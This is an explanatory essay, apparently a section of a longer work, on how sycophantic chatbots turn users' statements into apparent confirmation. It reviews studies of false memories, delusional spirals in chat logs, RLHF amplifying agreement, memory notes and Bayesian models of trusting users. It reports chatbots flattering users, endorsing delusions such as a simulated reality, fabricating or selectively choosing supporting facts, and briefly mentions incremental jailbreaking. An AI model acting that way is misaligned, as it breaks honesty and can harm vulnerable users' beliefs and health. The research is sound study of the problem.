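The chatbots in these experiments mostly gave harmless suggestions or trivia. In other studies, chatbots gave participants false details about something they had seen or read. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other groups first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

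The researchers instructed the responding chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. If a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The table shows the average number of the five false details that participants later reported as true.

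| Questions before the test | False memories straight away | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The comparison between the two chatbots is the most useful because both asked the same misleading questions. The rate of false memories was about ten percentage points higher with the chatbot that agreed and elaborated than with the scripted one. There was no clear difference between the scripted chatbot and a written survey, so putting the questions in a chat window had no clear effect by itself. After a week, participants who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than the group without questions. The gap between these two groups' rates of false memories had shrunk from about 26 percentage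 points to 16, but only because the group without questions had made more mistakes by then.

Of the memory experiments with chatbots, this one comes closest to showing a chatbot confirm a user's false belief. A participant stated something untrue, and the chatbot repeated it, approved of it and built on it. But unlike Ruth, the participant got the false belief from the chatbot, whose question had already mentioned the car. The follow-up questions were also about what had happened in the video, not where each detail came from. A participant who reported a car might have falsely remembered seeing one, which would be source confusion. Or the participant might have remembered that only the chatbot had mentioned it but trusted what seemed to be a police system, which would be misplaced trust without source confusion.

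A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested memory for sources more directly. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some participants then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that each group had 36 people and that the articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The misleading chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, mixed false points with true ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five were false.

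Participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot misremembered the most false points as being in the article and correctly recalled the fewest true ones. Those who had read a misleading summary made slightly more errors than the groups that had received no false information, but Hedrih reports that this difference could have been due to chance. The same kind of misinformation therefore seems to have impaired memory more in a conversation than in a written summary. Since participants answered soon afterwards and had no personal stake in the articles, the experiment can't show whether such errors would last, or whether people would make them about their own health or work.

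The agreeing chatbot in the robbery experiment raised people's confidence in their false memories, whereas people who talked to the misleading chatbot about an article were less confident in their memories than any other group that had seen a summary or had a discussion. This may be because the robbery chatbot kept telling participants they were right, while the other chatbot's false points clashed with what its users had just read. If so, Ruth's chatbot should make her more confident in her theory, since it agreed with her and she had read nothing that contradicted the theory.

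### From neutral ideas to beliefs

The AI Memory Gap experiment has less clear implications for beliefs. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately chose problems that would not stir up strong feelings, such as how to stay cool in summer. Participants also produced 40 ideas and 40 sentences in about 75 minutes, so they gave each idea very little thought. People should find it easier to remember the source of a theory they have worried about for weeks. Six participants said that sources were easier to identify on topics they knew well, and one was sure who had come up with the ideas about ocean plastic because they knew a lot about the subject. On the other hand, a chatbot may restate a worry a dozen times in a long conversation, whereas participants pasted in each of the chatbot's sentences only once.

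Some of the apparent errors in both mixed conditions may also have been reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. "With AI support" is a weaker claim than "the AI thought of it", and the researchers renamed that condition from "AI" to "withAI" because participants and the chatbot had worked together. Participants who typed their own suggestion into the chat and pasted back a tidier version could fairly have called the idea their own. Others may have seen their own idea again in the chatbot's words and reasonably answered that it had AI support.

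The experiment also had no group that worked with a human partner, so it doesn't show that chatbots confuse people more than colleagues do. The 36% of own ideas credited to AI support is about twice the comparable figure from Hollins and colleagues' two-column test, but the partners in that test never wrote up each other's ideas. A fair comparison would need a human partner who did the same writing as the chatbot.

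Even a clear externalising error would not be false confirmation. Unlike Ruth's theory, the suggestion "Each writes a paragraph" can't be true or false, and participants had no reason to treat the chatbot's sentence as evidence for it.

The closest experiments with real opinions measured what people thought of the chatbot's version at the time, not what they remembered later. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on only the rating, only the reasons or only the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but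 they changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly.

Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Most preferred it even when the AI had received only a number and had to supply all the reasons. Separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions and were more confident of them. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't make them edit more or like the AI's paragraphs less.

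These writers knew which paragraph was theirs and which was the AI's, so they had not confused the sources. They accepted a stronger version of their view, with reasons they might never have thought of, as a good account of what they believed. That could make them more likely to confuse the two versions later, because the AI's is close in meaning to their own and they have already endorsed it.

People also build on arguments a chatbot suggests. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society while an AI assistant, set up to favour one side, suggested how to continue. The researchers interviewed 19 writers straight afterwards, showing each a replay of their session, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. Writers tended to cover the topics the AI had suggested, and about 31% of the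 text in AI-assisted essays came from the AI. One interviewee said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions. Another accepted a sentence and, while knowing that the AI had written it, drew on personal experience to explain "'why' I said it".

The interviewees generally felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they had no control over which ideas the AI suggested. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two larger experiments with 2,582 people, in which writers' attitudes moved towards the position of a biased assistant. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Not noticing an influence is different from forgetting where an idea came from, but it gives people less reason to keep track of the source.

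The AI Memory Gap results suggest that, a week later, writers here who took an argument from the AI and supported it with their own experience would often claim it as theirs. Those who stated an opinion and accepted the AI's write-up would sometimes credit the AI with it. Neither prediction appears to have been tested on opinions or personal beliefs. Röttger and colleagues recorded how strongly each writer agreed with a proposal before the AI wrote anything. A follow-up could ask writers to recall that rating a week later, and their errors would show whether they had come to remember the AI's stronger version as their original opinion.

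## How a chatbot turns a user's statement into apparent agreement

Ruth could mistake the chatbot's reply for a second opinion only because it looked like one, even though much of its content came from her.

### One reply, part by part

Suppose that, after the remarks about mould and weekends, the chatbot also mentioned "sick building syndrome", told Ruth that her observation could matter to everyone on her floor, and offered to draft an email to the building manager.

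The chatbot starts with only Ruth's message. If it searches the web, it will probably search for ventilation and headaches, because those words are in her message.

The chatbot then restates Ruth's account, adding no facts but making it sound firmer. Her "wondering" about the ventilation becomes "noticing" a pattern, and "around then" becomes "after". The chatbot also combines one person's headaches and two people's tiredness into a single set of symptoms, which makes a single cause seem more likely. Ruth could easily mistake these changes for new information.

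The facts about mould and weekends may be new to her, but they are about buildings in general and don't show whether hers has mould. People use the term "sick building syndrome" when occupants feel unwell in a building and nobody has identified a specific cause. The term sounds like a diagnosis and gives her something to look up, but otherwise it is a technical name for the situation she described.

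Telling Ruth that her observation could matter to the whole floor adds no evidence that she is right. A ventilation fault would affect everyone, but that doesn't make a fault more likely. Sometimes a chatbot also adds drama. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected complaints from Reddit, including one from a user who had wanted help with dismissing a colleague. ChatGPT wrote an email that made the colleague a villain, then added a rousing paragraph about the user leading everyone into a new future, though the user had suggested neither idea.

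The offer of an email is also new. Ruth could use the email to ask when the contractors did the work, which would help her check her theory, but using it to report a ventilation problem would treat the theory as settled.

### The same pattern in real chat logs

In the conversations analysed for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot often rephrased and extrapolated what a user had said, then told the user that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. One user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience. The chatbot added its own judgement that the idea was important, calling it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy", and suggested exploring it further.

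The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some of these people answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. After reading samples, the researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might do, such as express romantic interest or claim that the chatbot is sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three previous messages as context. To check the scores, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people rating each message.

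The table covers the six codes for sycophancy. The middle column averages the rates of the 19 participants, so someone with 120,000 messages counts the same as someone with 125. The last column gives the number of messages flagged by Gemini that most human raters accepted in the check.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
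| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said (reflective summary) | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Claimed that other people admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explained away counterevidence | 2.7% | None flagged |

According to the paper's text, reflective summaries are the most common form of sycophancy, but praise and reassurance are well ahead in these figures. The rates for summaries and grand significance are also uncertain. Across all 28 codes, Gemini matched the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of .566 (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only .355 for summaries and .237 for grand significance. If only a third of the flagged summaries were genuine, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 36%, but nine messages are too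 few to tell.

Moore and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be better than people at spotting summaries. That is possible, but the human raters agreed well with one another about summaries (kappa = .739), so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. They barely agreed about grand significance (kappa = .167).

The sample is a larger limitation, because participants volunteered after feeling harmed and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots summarise more in such conversations than in ordinary ones, such as planning a holiday. Where the model was identified, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Messages that claimed grand significance tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, but the claims may not have caused this, since keen users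 may both invite them and keep talking.

### How training comes to favour agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score, and further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies. If the raters tend to prefer agreement, replies that agree with the user will tend to score higher. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs.

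Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised analysis of this effect, in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

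Take a simple case with only two possible replies, one that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard model of such choices, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of those odds. The rule then becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × 1.5^β.

With the same rater preference, training a model that originally agreed 30% of the time raises its agreement to about 39% at β = 1 and about 68% at β = 4. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 5%, even at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when the original model is confident of the answer whatever the user believes. A model can be that confident about the boiling point of water, but not about the air in Ruth's office.

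Under the same mathematics, raters who preferred corrections would push the model away from agreement. But in their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this made the model's behaviour drift in every set-up they tried.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI also suspected other parts of the update, including changes to memory, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

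### Premises and long conversations

A chatbot can also agree without stating an opinion, by answering a question as the user put it. If Ruth asks why new ventilation gives people headaches, a chatbot that responds with a list of mechanisms accepts that it does. Her wording may matter too. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which models agreed more with a belief when the user stated it in the first person than when the prompt credited it to someone else.

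Once the chatbot accepts a premise, its reply becomes part of the text it continues. The more of that text follows one pattern, the more that pattern tends to shape the next reply. People who try to break a model's safety rules exploit this by starting with harmless requests and building on each answer. A user who believes everything in the conversation can steer the model in the same way without meaning to.

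Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how much a conversation's history matters by using the same conversation with five models. The conversation was between OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of its 116 turns, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious, and begun helping Lee record evidence for the simulation. Each model then answered test messages, such as a proposal to stop taking psychiatric medication. It did so with no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116, and treated any earlier chatbot replies as its own.

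Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, including accepting a delusional premise and adding to it, and on four safe behaviours, including challenging the belief and suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history; no statistically reliable change |
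| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | By 50 turns, risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 and safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 |

A long conversation history doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. GPT-5.2 used it as evidence about Lee's condition. One reply quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and called it a warning sign of over-reliance. Claude often broke off to acknowledge that its earlier replies had fed the belief and to urge him to contact other people. But in one reply to the longest history, it told him that the awakening was real while advising him not to recruit followers.

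Gemini did this more often. After 50 turns, it disagreed with Lee's plan but accepted the belief behind it, urging him to keep taking his mood stabilisers and telling him that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. All five models gave little outright praise, and several of the most harmful replies contained none, so a check for flattery would have missed those replies.

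Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history, although repeating two of the cases five times each gave similar results. Lee's beliefs also grew more extreme as the conversation went on, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of its content. GPT-5 Instant had written the chatbot's side, so the results show how each model responds to a conversation it inherited, but not whether it would have led Lee to those beliefs itself.

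### What a chatbot remembers about the user

Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. Some store a short profile of the user, which can increase agreement with the user more than the full record of past conversations does. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, averaging 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged that the poster behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

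With no information about the user, the models were sycophantic between 30% and 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. For Llama 4 Scout, full conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles made no reliable difference. Neither reliably changed the rate for GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers suspect mattered more than what the profiles contained. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the user made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points.

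A chatbot's memory can also preserve a user's mistake and lose the correction. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They passed these to three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes and insert them into later conversations. They measured how often a model that could answer a question correctly by itself switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% when it had notes, depending on the memory system. On science questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and no more than 3.7% with notes.

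Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction of notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the discussion around it. With Mem0, the system that had produced the 41.2%, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). If the user had accepted the correction, however, the rate fell to 6.9%. Notes of correct beliefs were just as influential and often turned a model's wrong answers into right ones, so the notes seem to make a model follow the user whether or not the user is right.

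Ruth's chatbot might therefore store a note that the new ventilation is giving her headaches. If she asks a month later what could be causing them, without mentioning the office, the chatbot might bring up ventilation first. This could look much more like independent confirmation to her than anything in the first conversation, because her own statement of the theory is no longer on the screen. Neither study tested whether users draw that conclusion.

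### Summaries that check and summaries that endorse

Restating what someone has said is also part of good listening. A friend who asks Ruth, "So you think it's the ventilation?" gives her the chance to say she isn't sure. Counsellors restate partly for the same reason. Nicholls and colleagues note that even with delusions, a core principle of clinical practice is to engage with the patient's perspective and acknowledge their distress without confirming the belief. GPT-5.2 did this when it told Lee that what he described was "real as an experience" and then offered a different explanation for it.

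One way to distinguish the two kinds of summary is to ask whether the sentence would still be true if the belief were false. "You suspect that the ventilation is causing your headaches" is true of Ruth even if the ventilation isn't the cause, but "You've realised that the ventilation is causing your headaches" is not, because people can only realise what is true. The code for reflective summaries in Moore and colleagues' inventory covers both kinds. One of its examples is a reply telling a user who had described a magnetic energy system that they had "essentially outlined a system" that stores such energy in a plasma arc. The reply may be an accurate summary, but it reads as if the system would work. The 36.3% is therefore not a rate of endorsement, even if Gemini flagged every message correctly.

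Even if the chatbot tells Ruth that she is "wondering whether" the ventilation is to blame, it endorses the theory if it then lists only facts that fit. A summary meant to check understanding also has to leave her room to answer, and she has very little if the chatbot goes straight on to draft an email. Her answer could matter later as well. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, users who took back a mistaken claim greatly reduced its influence on later replies, whereas with Mem0 an assistant's objections alone barely did. If a summary prompts Ruth to say that she isn't sure about the dates, the chatbot may store her doubt along with her theory.

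## How much evidence a chatbot's agreement carries

A chatbot's agreement is still some evidence even if it agrees with almost everyone, provided it agrees with true beliefs more often than false ones. Probability theory shows how much the chatbot's agreement should raise Ruth's confidence in the ventilation theory, and what can happen if she gives that agreement too much weight.

### Counting agreement

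The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose Ruth thinks her theory is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. Five engineers inspect the building separately. Each is three times as likely to blame the ventilation if it is at fault as if it isn't. If the first engineer blames it, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. If all five do, Ruth can multiply her starting odds by 3 five times, which gives 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

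She can multiply like this only if the verdicts are independent, meaning that, given the true state of the ventilation, one engineer's verdict doesn't make another's more or less likely. If one engineer inspected the building and the other four just signed the report, the five agreements contain one judgement and the odds are 3 to 1. If all five would have blamed the ventilation whatever they found, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

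A real chatbot probably falls somewhere in between. If one agrees with 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, which raises Ruth's confidence in her theory from 50% to only 53%. Its disagreement would be stronger evidence, because it disagrees with 20% of false theories and 10% of true ones, so a single objection should halve her odds. Asking again in the same conversation adds little evidence, since each new reply draws on the earlier ones.

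### A perfect reasoner who trusts the chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, the paper mentioned earlier for its flawless but trusting user, follows these sums through a whole conversation. In it, Kartik Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

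1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts, such as news headlines. Each fact favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks a reply that reports one fact. In some rounds it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two at random. In the others it is sycophantic and gives whichever reply will most raise her confidence in the view she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
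4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The "naive" user believes the bot is always impartial, so for her a reply that supports a view has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. If she starts from even odds and receives 12 more replies for the view than against it, her odds are 1.5 to the 12th power, about 130 to 1, and she is 99.2% sure. With 11 more, she would be 98.9% sure.

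Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. They varied the share of sycophantic rounds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. Spirals are rare when the bot is always impartial, because most replies favour the truth. The chance that the false view ever gets 12 replies ahead is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. When the bot is always sycophantic, half of the conversations end in a spiral. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, and the view the user comes to believe depends largely on the opinion she happens to state first.

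The researchers also simulated a bot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every setting above zero. Made-up claims can therefore mislead users even when they are random, but they do so more often when they are tailored to the user's opinion.

They then changed the bot, the user or both. A strictly factual bot can choose which fact to report but can't invent one. An "informed" user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, but has to work out from the conversation how often the bot is being sycophantic.

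| User | Bot | Catastrophic spirals, compared with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May fabricate | More frequent at every sycophancy rate from 0.1 up, reaching 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 |
| Naive | Strictly factual | Less frequent than with fabrication, but still above the impartial level from 0.1 up |
| Informed | May fabricate | Far less frequent than for naive users; above the impartial level from 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from about 0.6 |
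| Informed | Strictly factual | Less frequent than for naive users, but above the impartial level from 0.2 up and rising with the rate |

### How true facts can mislead

In the model, a bot can mislead a user even when every fact it reports is true. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot is factual but always sycophantic. It chooses between two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of favouring safety, and reports one that supports the user if it can. Both facts favour safety 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so 64% of its replies support the false view, although only 40% of the facts do.

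The naive user treats each reply as a fact picked at random, so she misjudges how much evidence it carries. When the bot supports her view, she multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. She should multiply them by only about 1.3, because the bot would find a supporting fact 84% of the time if her view were true and 64% of the time if it were false. When the bot opposes her view, she divides the odds by 1.5, but she should divide them by 2.25, because the bot opposes her only when it finds no supporting fact.

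At first these mistakes may do little harm. When she is undecided, she states each view half the time, and 40% of the replies favour the false one, the same share as from an impartial bot. But the more she believes the false view, the more often she states it and the more replies support it. Once she is more than about 71% sure of it, most replies favour it. If she starts at 50%, three more replies for the false view than against it are enough to take her past that point.

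### What an informed user can detect

The informed user starts out thinking that every rate of sycophancy is equally likely. After each reply, she revises her belief about the rate as well as her belief about vaccines.

Strong sycophancy is easy to detect because the bot agrees too often. A fabricating bot that is sycophantic in 90% of rounds will support a false view 94% of the time, while an impartial bot would support even a true view only 60% of the time. The user soon stops trusting the replies and ends up near even odds. She learns little about vaccines, but she doesn't become falsely certain.

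If the bot is sycophantic in only 20% of rounds, it supports a false view 52% of the time. That lies between the 40% a user would expect from an impartial bot if her view were false and the 60% she would expect if it were true. She needs many rounds to tell these possibilities apart, and she may get an unlucky run of replies first.

For informed users, the factual bot was more dangerous than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, and the figures are consistent with this. Even when it is always sycophantic, the factual bot supports a false view 64% of the time, close to the 60% of the time that an impartial bot would support a true one. The user could expose the bot by arguing the opposite, because it would also support that view 84% of the time. But in the model, she states the opposite view less often as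 she becomes more certain of her own.

In the model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the risk. If a user correctly understands the bot's strategy, then across all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view is at most about 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues argue, fairly, that small increases still matter when a billion people use chatbots. Real users who have only read that chatbots flatter people know much less than the model's informed user, who has an exact description of how the bot chooses its replies. A later section discusses warnings as a remedy.

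### Changing the assumptions

The model shows that an agreeable chatbot can mislead someone who reasons perfectly. How often this happens to real people depends on several assumptions.

One is that the question has only two possible answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) allows any number. The user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to her belief in it, and the chatbot gives examples of what she would see if that hypothesis were true. She treats these examples as ordinary evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change, so as a group they learn nothing, yet each user tends to grow surer of something. More possible answers can make the outcome worse. If Ruth thought the ventilation, the lighting, her screen and her workload equally likely to cause her headaches, and only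 one did, about three in four users like her would eventually become sure of the wrong cause. Batista and Griffiths also tested their account with a number puzzle, which the next section describes.

The share of sycophantic replies is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues estimate 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths report that in only 14.7% of cases in the same benchmark, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The lower figure may be the better guide for a user with a false belief, although both come from medical and mathematical questions, which usually have a clear answer.

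In the model, the user also gets all her evidence from the bot. Outside evidence would help, but less than it should if she has already overcounted the bot's agreement. Suppose Ruth has reached odds of 130 to 1 that the ventilation is harmful by letting each of 12 worthless replies multiply her odds by 1.5. An air test then finds nothing, a result ten times more probable if the ventilation is harmless. Her odds fall to 13 to 1, so she is still 93% sure. If she had given the replies no weight, the same test would have taken her from 50% to 9%.

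Other people might also correct the user, or she might mislead them. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, adds a simulated friend who talks to the user after she has used the chatbot and treats her as an ordinary honest source. At a high rate of sycophancy, naive users became deluded about 45% of the time, and informed users almost never did. Yet informed users distorted the friend's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as naive users did. Konigsberg suggests that moderate opinions spread because they raise no suspicion, but that can't explain the result, because the simulated friend trusts every speaker equally. A likelier cause is the measure of distortion, which compares the friend with someone whose source had used an impartial bot and learned the truth. An informed user who learned nothing therefore counts as spreading bias, even if she passes on only her own uncertainty. The simulations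 also don't test whether talking to people would correct a user's beliefs, because the friend has no evidence to offer her.

Another assumption is that the chatbot responds only to what the user has just said, so if she expresses a doubt, it supports the doubt. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the 19 people's chat logs described in the previous section to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of further ones, and how quickly the effect faded. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved within half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later replies took about two and a half turns to halve, so it built up over the conversation. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion, while the user's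 messages raised them by about a quarter.

If those estimates are right, real chatbots may be slower than the simulated bot to express doubt after a user does, which would make it harder for the user to leave a spiral. But the study can't establish cause and effect. Part of the pattern may reflect conversations that stayed on one subject, and the AI system that labeled messages as delusional made some errors.

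The assumption that users take the chatbot for an impartial source may be too pessimistic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that sycophantic advice on average brought people with opposite leanings closer together. They suggest that people expect some flattery and correct for it, so that only an unexpected amount misleads them. Their chatbot also gave people facts and counterarguments, whereas each of the simulated bot's replies contains a single fact. Users can check an argument themselves, and a good argument has some value even when it comes from a source that always agrees.

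Finally, the simulated user never checks a reply. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best with a model that shifts some of its answers towards what users already believe. Ruth would probably check if the chatbot dismissed her theory, and might not if it agreed. On this account, a company could have a reason to make its model agreeable even if users didn't enjoy being agreed with.

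### Whether people discount a repeated source

Five signatures on one report count as one judgement. Psychologists have tested whether people count repeated support from a single source as one judgement, mostly using newspaper articles, opinions and social media posts.

In the first experiment of *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments from an invented discussion among New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some read one comment in favour, and others read three, either from three different people or all from the same person. They then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported the idea. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three from the same person, and 72% after three from different people. One person's repetition therefore raised the estimate by about 60%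 as much as two extra supporters did. Across their experiments, Weaver and colleagues estimated that one repeated voice had 90% as much influence as three voices, which is well above what these increases suggest.

The result was the same among these students who correctly remembered how many people had commented, so they had not simply lost track of who was speaking. In another experiment, students read one person's email either once or three times on the same page. Repeating the email raised their estimate of support from 38% to 44%, even among those who knew that the copies were identical.

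Knowing the group's opinion protected people from the effect of repetition only briefly. Students at Princeton knew that most other students opposed adding professional schools. One student's repeated argument in favour didn't change their estimate of general support when they answered immediately, but it did when they first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. Weaver and colleagues think the argument still felt familiar by then, but the reason for its familiarity had become less obvious.

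All these students were judging how popular an opinion was rather than whether it was true. Weaver and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one student's three arguments for a new exam persuaded people no more than a single argument did.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) came closer to Ruth's situation by measuring belief in a claim. In the first experiment, 240 participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. Compared with the group that read one article on each side, four experts raised confidence in the claim by 15 points out of 100, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. The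 two-point difference could easily have been due to chance. The pattern was the same among participants who identified every source correctly.

In a later experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources, a third said both were equally believable, and the rest chose the same source. Even those who had chosen different sources were 14 points more confident after reading four articles based on one expert, compared with 20 points when the articles were based on four experts. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a tendency to give articles that shared a source somewhat less weight.

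People did much better when asked whether somebody had seen a bear at a school. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness cited in four articles raised it by only 4, which was not a reliable increase. People presumably realised that retelling a sighting doesn't add another witness. Nobody has inspected Ruth's ventilation. But a chatbot's reply about mould and symptoms reads more like economic analysis than a witness's report, so she may be less likely to ask whether anyone has inspected it.

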